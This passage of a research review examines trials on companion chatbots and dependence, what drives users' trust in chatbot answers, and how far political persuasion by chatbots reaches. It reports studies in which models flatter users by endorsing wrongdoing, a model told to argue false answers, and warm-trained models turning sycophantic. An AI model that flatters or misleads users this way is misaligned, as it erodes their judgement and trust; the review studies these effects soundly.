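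None of this measurably improved people's wellbeing. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects. Warm chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

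People who discussed their feelings finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. They did no worse than people in the single-conversation study, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that emotional conversations took time from something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

### Why wanting more and enjoying less looks like dependence

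The difference between wanting and liking matters because people usually cut back on something once they stop enjoying it. Research on drugs and gambling has found that this doesn't always happen, and that a person can keep spending time and money on something that gives them very little enjoyment.

Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in individuals as well as in the averages. They counted participants as showing signs of dependency if their separation distress rose over the month while they rated the chatbot as less likeable and engaging. This was true of 23.0% of participants. For 45.2%, distress and ratings both rose. Compared with cold chatbots, warm ones produced one additional person with the dependency pattern for every 23 users, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Compared with cold chatbots and policy debates, warm chatbots and emotional conversations together produced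 one for every 11 users, an increase of about 9 percentage points.

This is reasonable evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how people's feelings about it develop, but weaker evidence of dependence, because other things could produce the same pattern.

The main problem is timing, because most of the rise in distress came in the final week. In the first three weeks, participants who said they were sad that the conversations had finished were facing a weekend without the chatbot, but in the fourth they were about to lose it for good. They may have been no more attached than before but had more to lose. Some may also have been sorry to lose a paid daily routine, as 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study. That would explain why distress rose even among people whose chatbot was cold and formal. It doesn't explain why distress rose faster with the warm versions, but that difference was small.

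The fall in enjoyment could be the ordinary loss of novelty. The warm chatbots started with much higher ratings, so their ratings had further to fall, and after 20 conversations people still found them more engaging than the cold ones. Friendships and marriages also lose their early excitement while the bond grows stronger. Kirk and colleagues address this objection, arguing that people in a healthy relationship come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood. That is a fair point, although five or ten minutes a day on set topics may not be enough for any relationship to deepen.

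The main analysis also classifies individuals loosely, using only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment and sadness each changed by a point or two falls into the same category as someone in real distress. Someone can also feel sad at an ending without feeling an urge to return. The researchers decided when people would talk and for how long, so nobody could use the chatbot compulsively, or lose interest and stop without giving up some pay.

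### Replika against word games, and ChatGPT by voice and text

A trial with a non-AI control group can measure the effect of using a chatbot at all, which the comparison of warm and cold chatbots could not. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished, split almost equally between the groups. Participants sent screenshots as proof that they had done the task, which they did on an average of 6.6 days a week.

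The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, social health or how participants thought the task affected their relationships. These null results are much less precise than those of Kirk and colleagues. With about 78 people per group, the study would reliably detect only differences of around 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

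The Replika group did report a stronger desire to connect socially after one week and after two, by almost half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. However, the questions were about wanting company, support or someone to talk to "right now" and didn't specify from whom, so some people may have had Replika in mind.

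Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued to use it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. The researchers had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it was considerably less so. This is good evidence against the idea that three weeks with a companion app will hook most people. But the games are among the most successful daily habits on the internet, and the participants had not chosen Replika themselves. The 14 users who continued matter more for the question of dependence than the 51 who stopped, and the survey shows only that six of the 14 were still using the app.

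The larger trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 981 participants, who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the researchers assigned them at random to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Across all nine combinations, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, so either change could have come from the time of year or from taking part in a study.

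The trial's most worrying finding is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. These associations were all small. More importantly, participants chose how far to exceed the five-minute minimum, so random assignment to voice or text can't show whether heavy use caused the loneliness.

The table separates the comparisons that chance created from the associations that the researchers merely observed.

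| Trial | People | Assigned at random | Observed association only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold chatbot, four weeks | 1,996 | Warmth, topic, memory | More goodbyes after a month than after one conversation |
| ChatGPT, four weeks | 981 | Text or voice, topic | Longer use with more loneliness and dependence |
| Replika or word games, three weeks | 183 | Replika or games | Seeing Replika as humanlike with reporting a larger social effect |

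The association in the last row is fairly strong (a correlation of 0.52). People who credited Replika with feelings or consciousness also said it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But their scores on the separate questionnaire about social health were no different. General enthusiasm for the chatbot may have inclined them to think both that it had a mind and that it was doing them good. More vulnerable participants, such as those with more mental health conditions or lower self-esteem, did not report larger effects.

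### How a bond with a chatbot develops

Smaller studies described by Guingrich and Graziano had mixed results on whether people grow closer to a chatbot over time. In one from 2021, 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT. They liked it less and told it less as time went on, and did not come to see it as a friend. But interviews with 28 recent Replika users over 12 weeks showed relationships forming gradually, much as they do between people.

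The difference may be partly because Mitsuku was a simpler program. The Replika users had also chosen a companion app and could leave it whenever they liked, so those who remained probably included more people who enjoyed it, whereas in the Mitsuku study, the researchers told participants to get to know the chatbot.

In a five-week study from 2025, 89 people used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot for social and emotional conversations every day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. Over the five weeks, the first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and increasingly reported that they liked spending time with other people.

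In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 of them to talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. At first, participants saw Study Bot quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. How they saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they would see Study Bot.

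A bond with a chatbot may therefore depend heavily on what the user brings to it. If someone can begin, after three conversations, to see a generic chatbot as they see their companion, their relationship with the companion may be less unusual than it seems. But Hwang and colleagues asked how people perceived the chatbots, and two friends can seem equally kind and intelligent without being interchangeable. The study also had no comparison group of people new to AI companions, who might have warmed to Study Bot at a different rate.

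### The dispute over attachment and addiction

These trials use "attachment" for fairly mild feelings, such as sadness. In psychology, the word has a stricter meaning, which comes from research on children and their parents. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort when distressed (a safe haven), feels confident enough to explore the world because of them (a secure base), and is upset by separation. Kirk and colleagues' main measure resembles only the last of these.

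A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* applied this stricter standard to research on chatbots and social robots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 studies and concluded that the evidence did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The bonds could still be meaningful. In one of the studies, 90% of surveyed students who used Replika said they felt moderate to high social support from it. That is evidence of companionship, but it doesn't show that the students had a secure base.

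The reviewers similarly argue that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not a disorder. Use becomes a problem when people lose control over it, let it crowd out other parts of their lives or carry on despite real harm. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, also question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

The review gives better evidence of loose language than of how common serious problems are. It interprets selected studies instead of combining their results statistically, and the selection had to be checked and partly rebuilt because the detailed records of the original search had been lost. The 12 studies are not a complete set, and they cover robots as well as chatbots. They don't demonstrate addiction, but they don't rule it out either, particularly if few of them measured loss of control.

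*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026) describes the work of researchers who see signs of addiction in people's own accounts. They assessed 334 Reddit posts, mostly by people worried about their own use, against six standard components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some people said they couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, and had seen their work, studies or relationships suffer. One reported chest pain when not chatting with AI.

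These are the kinds of harm that Impram and Szabo's definition requires, so chatbot addiction shouldn't be dismissed as just a misunderstanding of ordinary habits. But the people who post about addiction think they have a problem, so their posts can show what a problem looks like but not how many users have one or whether the chatbot caused it. Some described endless loops of questions and answers without any companionship, so addiction to a chatbot may not always involve attachment.

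Questionnaires often fail to separate attachment from dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of how researchers define problematic AI use, cites a study that defines addiction to generative AI partly as excessive attachment. That definition almost guarantees a correlation between attachment and addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales adapted from research on other addictions may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who panics when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline might score highly on "withdrawal" without being emotionally attached to it.

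Grief over a changed chatbot is also ambiguous evidence of dependence. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described anger, distress and loss, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a newer study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. But people also grieve for pets and friends without being considered addicted. An October 2026 editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes looking instead at whether someone remains unable to adapt to the loss, with lasting distress or disruption to daily life. It presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established condition.

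### What would tell habit, attachment and addiction apart

Three people who open the same companion app at ten every night and talk for an hour might look identical in the company's usage data. The first does it because the phone is by the bed. The second has come to rely on one character for comfort after a bad day. The third has promised several times to stop, is losing sleep and has had a warning at work.

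Randomly taking the app away for a fortnight would distinguish the three people better than asking how sad they were on a Friday. The first would probably read a book instead and hardly notice. The other two might both be upset, so the next step would be to offer them an equally capable chatbot with a different personality and no memory of them. The replacement should be little comfort to the second person if their bond is with a particular character, but it might work nearly as well for the third if they mainly need something to chat with.

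Showing that users are attached to a chatbot in the strict sense would take more evidence. Researchers could record whether people turn to the chatbot when distressed, whether doing so calms them more than another pleasant activity would, and whether the chatbot serves as a secure base, meaning that having it makes them more willing to try difficult things, such as going to a party alone.

To distinguish addiction from habit, researchers need to see what happens when people try to cut down. They could ask users to set their own limit, check the app's logs to see whether they keep to it, and follow their sleep, work and relationships for several months. Exceeding the limit once without concern is a habit, but repeatedly failing to keep to it, with growing harm that the person recognises and regrets, would be much closer to what clinicians mean by addiction.

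Such a study would also have to be large. If one user in a hundred became addicted, a group as large as the one in the Replika trial would have a 46% chance of including no addicted users. The roughly 800 people who talked to a warm chatbot for a month would include about eight, too few to noticeably change the group's average wellbeing. The averages in these trials are therefore compatible with serious harm to a small minority.

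## How do users come to trust a chatbot, and is the trust warranted?

Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a pension feel no attachment to it, but they still have to decide whether to believe its answer. They often don't know enough to judge the answer itself, so they rely on other signs, such as how the chatbot talks, how well it seems to understand their situation, whether it agrees with them and whether it has been right before. Researchers have tested each of these signs, although many measured whether people followed the chatbot's advice rather than whether they trusted it.

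### Conversational style and warmth

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style alone leads people to trust false information. In their Penn State experiment, 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant each sent it one prompt from a prepared list. The replies were either more or less conversational and contained false health information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. McVerry reports that participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was blatantly wrong.

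The researchers' explanation is that many people assume a machine lacks intuition and can't make subjective judgements, and that fluent conversation weakens this assumption. Sundar adds that a reply to someone's exact question seems tailored to them.

Warmth is narrower than conversational style, and a developer can add it without changing the facts in an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot's answers, three of them right and three wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot answered the malaria mosquito instead of the correct answer, a tigress from Champawat. The researchers randomly gave each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one rewrote the neutral answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and a friendly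 offer to explore the subject further.

People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm, even though they could search the web and earned £0.10 for each correct answer. The experiment measured trust as a general attitude to chatbots, so it shows that warmth increased reliance but doesn't establish that greater trust was the reason.

### Answers fitted to the user

In their flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues measured trust as well as persuasion and reliance. In every version, the assistant used the same prepared arguments that the experts' risk estimates and budget were too high. Some versions added praise and emojis, some explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, some did both, and the plain version did neither.

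Neither warmth nor contextualisation clearly changed trust in the assistant, either in ratings of its competence or in how people felt about depending on it. The plain version was the most persuasive, though the version with both features did about as well. Adding only warmth or only contextualisation reduced the shift in people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100.

The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the assistant look less competent, and that references to people's backgrounds, which added about 21 words to an answer, may have diluted its arguments. They did not test either explanation. Participants rated even the neutral versions 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so adding more warmth may have made little difference.

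The assistant's manner had no detectable effect on decisions. Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on which of the four versions they used. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. However, every participant heard from the assistant last, and the experts could not reply. The scenario was also invented, so a bad decision had no real consequences.

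People who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to follow it. But they gave these ratings after making their decision, so agreeing with the assistant may have made it seem more competent.

A chatbot can use what it knows about a user to change how it presents an argument, such as by explaining flood barriers to a nurse in terms of triage. It can also change the advice itself, such as by giving different sleep advice to a nurse who works nights. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind of tailoring in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial with 2,302 British adults. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. For a randomly chosen half of these people, the chatbot could see their demographic details, questionnaire answers and what they had written about their problem.

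Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people with the informed chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The difference is small, and its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The researchers think the informed chatbot gave more useful and feasible advice. If so, people had a good reason to follow that advice more often, whether or not they trusted the chatbot more.

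### Agreement

Telling people that they are right seems to raise trust more dependably than warmth does. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the *Science* study that Tappin criticised, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed users' conduct. They tested the models on everyday requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

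Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The averages for the three sets of material were 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate was zero. On everyday requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so a 48-point difference would put the models at 87%, whereas a 48% relative increase would put them at only 58%.

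These rates also exclude replies with no clear judgement. For the typical model, only about 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts were explicit enough to count, so an endorsement rate of 47% means it openly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the acts. Models avoided judgement far more often than they approved, but this may still do harm, because the researchers found that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval.

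The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot.

People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among people who had only imagined a dispute. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, which are closer to behaviour than ratings are. In these messages, half of those the chatbot had agreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those it had criticised.

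Participants also found the sycophantic chatbot more trustworthy. In the live conversations, they rated its competence 0.43 points higher and its integrity 0.45 points higher than the critical chatbot's, and their likelihood of returning to it 0.61 points (13%) higher. In the two experiments that made this comparison, trust was 6% to 9% higher for the sycophantic chatbot. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

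One of the experiments also varied the tone of the reply separately from its content. A warm, humanlike tone did not clearly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect came from the agreement itself.

It is less clear whether agreement raised trust or criticism lowered it, because the experiments had no neutral version. Tappin's objection that the critical chatbot was too harsh also applies here, since few people warm to an adviser who has just criticised them. Either way, if a company compared two such versions of a product, user ratings would favour the agreeable one, as they did before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

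### Past success

A record of being right is a much better reason for trust than flattery. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use such a record. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

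During the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students adopted its answer when it disagreed with them, and how likely they said they were to follow its advice in real life.

| Adviser's record | First question | Fourth question | Fifth question | Would follow in real life (1–7) |
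|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% | 2.5 |

Most students were willing to believe the adviser at first, but became less willing as they saw it make mistakes. The share who followed its advice rose again at the fifth question because the researchers had picked one that the student felt unsure about. Judging by their stated confidence, about 40% of students would have changed their answer to such a question by chance, but 61% followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row.

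The students knew that this adviser was often wrong, but not why. They thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them, although the researchers had told it to argue for false answers. A list of errors is poor evidence of whether an adviser is acting in the user's interest.

The second experiment was the same except that students did not learn the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues report that, with feedback, people followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for helpful models and 48% for unhelpful ones.

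Ordinary use often resembles the version without feedback. Someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice won't find out how the job would have gone. If their career goes badly, the cause may be the advice, the economy or bad luck. A person can use a chatbot for years and come to trust it through familiarity, without learning how often it is right.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65%, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. Since GPT-4.5 had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, these rates may be higher than for a chatbot that just gives its best answer.

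### What calibrated trust looks like

How well users judge a chatbot's answers depends on how often they follow the right ones as well as the wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ana follows 95% of the wrong answers, and Ben follows 40% of them. If Ben also follows 90% of the right answers, he can often tell when the chatbot is wrong. Carol follows 40% of the answers whether they are right or wrong, so she avoids as many errors as Ben does, but only by rejecting most of the good advice too.

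The table assumes that Ana follows 95% of the right answers too, and that anyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one half the time.

| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Questions right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 | 19 | 76.5 |
| Ben | 72 | 8 | 78 |
| Carol | 32 | 8 | 38 |

Ben's trust is calibrated, because it falls when the chatbot is unreliable. Ana's and Carol's trust stays the same whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Yet Ana does almost as well as Ben, since believing a good adviser nearly every time is a fairly sensible policy. Her policy is much worse when the chatbot is less accurate. If it were right half the time, Ana would get about 49 questions right and Ben 60. Every error also counts equally in the total, although one of the 11 extra wrong answers Ana accepts could give the wrong dose of a medicine.

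The Penn State experiment shows that conversational style can make people believe false claims. Because every answer in the experiment was false, it can't show whether that style makes people worse at distinguishing false claims from true ones.

The experiment by Jones and colleagues allows a better test. On the fifth question, students adopted 76% of the adviser's correct answers and 82% of its incorrect ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. Their trust depended on the adviser's record, but they showed no sign that they could tell a good argument from a bad one.

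People can sometimes judge advice better when the argument for it is visibly poor. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. Chatbot users seldom get such a clear warning, because chatbots can usually write a plausible justification for a wrong answer.

### Is the advice good enough to follow?

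In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the comparison group, which had talked to the same model about hobbies and interests, 59.5% said they had followed some advice from it.

These figures are self-reported, and some of the advice probably matched what people already meant to do. If a chatbot tells someone with a bad back to walk more and they do, the advice may have had little effect.

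Participants followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, about as often as they followed trivial advice. The researchers are concerned that people do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. This is a reason for caution, but high-stakes advice can be sound, so following it often isn't evidence of poor calibration. The researchers screened the chatbot's messages and replaced any that seemed harmful, and a later review found that only 0.09% of messages had been potentially harmful. Participants therefore had almost no dangerous advice to reject, so the trial can't show whether they would have rejected it.

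Following the chatbot's advice on a problem did not leave people measurably better off than those who had discussed a hobby. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group. Two to three weeks later, the groups differed by −0.02 on a combined measure of wellbeing (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). About 6% to 8% of people in every group had developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, so there was no sign that advice harmed a minority more than ordinary chat did.

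Within each group, people who had followed advice reported better wellbeing than people who had not. But this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped, or neither. Three weeks is also a short time to judge career advice. Still, most participants acted on the advice, and those who discussed their problem showed no detectable benefit over those who discussed a hobby. A high rate of following advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice was valuable.

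In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared chatbots' advice on wellbeing with the most popular replies from Reddit, and ranked the chatbots' advice higher overall and for effectiveness. This partly answers Cheng and colleagues, who also used Reddit as a standard, because a chatbot may be more inclined than a crowd to take the user's side and still give better practical suggestions. However, the experts also rated the chatbots as warmer, which may have contributed to the ranking.

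Financial advice is easier to check against a standard. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, Taha Choukhmane found that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. But the AI was poor at adjusting spending after a change in income, and it let investment portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. A user with calibrated trust would therefore rely on it for a savings plan but be more careful with its spending advice after losing a job. Few users could know this from experience, because most people rarely lose their jobs.

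Warmth can also be a misleading sign of quality. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained models on replies rewritten to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and sound like a close friend. Although the rewriting instructions required every fact to stay the same, the resulting models were less reliable and more sycophantic. In *The Decision to Verify*, the researchers kept the warm and neutral chatbots equally accurate. In a real product, the warm version that persuades people to accept more wrong answers may also produce more of them.

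### Warnings, sources and checking tools

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes, but such warnings seem to have little effect. One version of the Penn State health assistant had a small icon warning that its information might be incorrect, but the icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Jones and colleagues told their students to think critically because the adviser might sometimes be wrong, but most still followed its advice on the fifth question. Sponsorship labels in the ebook experiments were not clearly effective either.

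A disclaimer might raise trust by making the system seem honest. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three positions or none at all. One participant wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The disclaimer's position had no clear effect on how much people said it had influenced them.

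This is weak evidence that disclaimers backfire. It comes from a few comments in a small survey, and the participants read paragraphs instead of using a chatbot. The measure of influence is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.26 from people who saw one in a banner at the top. But the idea is plausible enough to need a proper test, since people tend to think well of an adviser who admits they can be wrong.

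Checking a chatbot's claims works better than being warned about them, at least for users who do check. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a button that showed whether evidence supported the chatbot's claim. The button was optional for one group, and nearly half of them used it. Another group had to click it before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked.

The compulsory version provides stronger evidence, because people who choose to check may already have been suspicious. But compulsory checks would be tiresome in a product that someone uses thirty times a day, and people might soon click without reading. Because the chatbot in this study was always wrong, the study also could not test whether the button leaves people's trust in correct answers intact, as a good checking tool would have to do.

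*The Decision to Verify* shows that people use an optional check unevenly. The researchers put a web search button beside the chatbot and recorded which pages participants visited. Some people checked every answer, including those who wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Others never checked anything. The decision depended mainly on people's existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the particular answer. Many behaved like Ana or Carol in the worked example, and few like Ben.

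Searching the web did not predict higher accuracy either, but consulting another AI tool did. This finding may be specific to the questions, which the researchers chose because ordinary search results were confusing or misleading. However, *The Decision to Verify* cites five experiments on false news in which looking up a story online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

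Links to sources are a common remedy in commercial chatbots, but they can help only if people open them. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* seldom did, and links from the chatbot accounted for just 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. Links may therefore reassure people who never read them. The review also finds that access to sources may help people who do read them identify wrong answers.

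According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, an AI's explanations can make people rely on it more without improving their decisions. Designs that require more effort from users, such as making them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, can reduce overreliance.

A chatbot could also say when it is unsure. In an earlier experiment that Yazan and colleagues cite, people trusted a search tool built on a language model less, and agreed with it less often, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Of these remedies, only this one could help Ana judge which answers to doubt without checking another source. It would work only if the chatbot's expressions of doubt matched its errors. If it sounded equally unsure about everything, Ana would come to distrust all its answers, as Carol does.

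### What people say about trust and what they do

Surveys on who trusts chatbots often study people who already use them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who use chatbots for emotional support. Trust was higher among people who thought the chatbot protected their privacy, adapted to them and seemed human, and lower among those who thought it was biased. Privacy mattered more to women's trust than to men's. Seeming human was more strongly linked to trust in Britain and the United States than in the other countries.

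These are associations between answers in one questionnaire, so they can't show what causes trust. A person who trusts a chatbot for some other reason may also assume their information stays private. People who find a chatbot well adapted to them also say they trust it more, but when Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned contextualised answers, trust did not clearly change.

The survey also suggests that some people use chatbots for emotional support without much regard to trust. Among people with more education or higher incomes, those who trusted chatbots more also used them more. Among older people and those of lower socioeconomic status, trust did not predict use. Practical benefits mattered instead, such as being able to talk at any hour without being judged.

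The experiments show larger gaps between stated trust and influence. Most students followed the adviser that had always been wrong, but when asked shortly afterwards if they would follow it in real life, students gave it a score of only 2.5 out of 7. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who thought they knew more about AI trusted the assistant less but relied on it more, perhaps because they overrated their ability to judge its arguments.

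In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. People who believed they were reading an AI's reply rated its author 0.56 points lower for competence and 1.09 points lower for integrity on a seven-point scale. But the sycophantic reply made them just as sure that they were in the right, and just as reluctant to apologise, as people who believed it came from a person.

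## Do the effects appear outside experiments?

In most experiments on persuasion and trust, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot, which guaranteed that it reached them. Its effect on a whole population depends on how many people it reaches in ordinary life and how long the effect lasts, as well as on how persuasive it is:

population effect = share reached × effect on those reached × share that lasts

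### Two invented chatbots

Suppose a political campaign releases a chatbot that argues for its candidate, and one adult in a hundred finishes a conversation with it. The conversation raises support for the candidate among these adults by 10 percentage points, and 40% of that increase remains on election day. Support among all adults then rises by 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 percentage points, or four people in 10,000.

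An everyday assistant that leans slightly towards the same candidate might raise support by only 1 pp among the people it reaches. If it reached half of all adults and its effect lasted equally well, overall support would rise by 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 pp, or 20 people in 10,000. This total effect is five times as large because the assistant reaches fifty times as many people, with a tenth of the effect on each.

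Researchers have measured the effect on those reached better than the other two inputs, although mostly in paid volunteers. They know less about how much of that effect lasts. The 40% in these examples is close to the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found remained a month after their UK conversations. In the later contest between AI and human persuaders, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than the same conversation months earlier.

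The share of people reached is mostly a guess, and it is the figure that differs most between the two examples. Pew's survey found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, so an assistant could in principle reach about half of adults. But most users might never raise a topic that would let it mention the candidate.

Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that the people a chatbot reaches are as persuadable as the people in the experiment. People who finish a conversation with a campaign's chatbot may already support the candidate, which would make the true effect smaller than 0.04 pp. The formula also leaves out the effect of any rival campaign's chatbot.

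### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign can pay to reach more people. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, which comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In it, Chen, Kalla, Le and three co-authors worked out the cost of three ways of getting Americans to talk to a political chatbot: advertising on Meta's platforms, advertising there with an offer of $1 for taking part, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

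| Way of recruiting people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The researchers calculated the third column from the second by assuming that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so 20 conversations would win one supporter. In their own experiment on immigration, a conversation raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 a month later. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on finding people to talk to it.

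The $100 for traditional methods is much less certain. In the experiment, a video of a person making the same case had about the same effect as the chatbot, but people pay less attention to an advertisement before a YouTube video. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in that setting. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. At five cents a view, that gives $100 per persuaded voter.

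With the median answer, the lasting effect would be 0.7 pp and the cost about $7, far less than with a chatbot. The researchers chose the lowest answer because field experiments have often found almost no effect from campaign advertising and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they didn't reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way, even though people from Prolific engaged with it more than people from Meta did. If only half its effect survived outside the experiment, persuading a voter would cost between $96 and $148. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that the participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

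The estimate also uses the effects of older models. In the newer experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, about 50% more than the older models did. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost would fall to between roughly $32 and $49. All these figures are plausible, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is cheaper.

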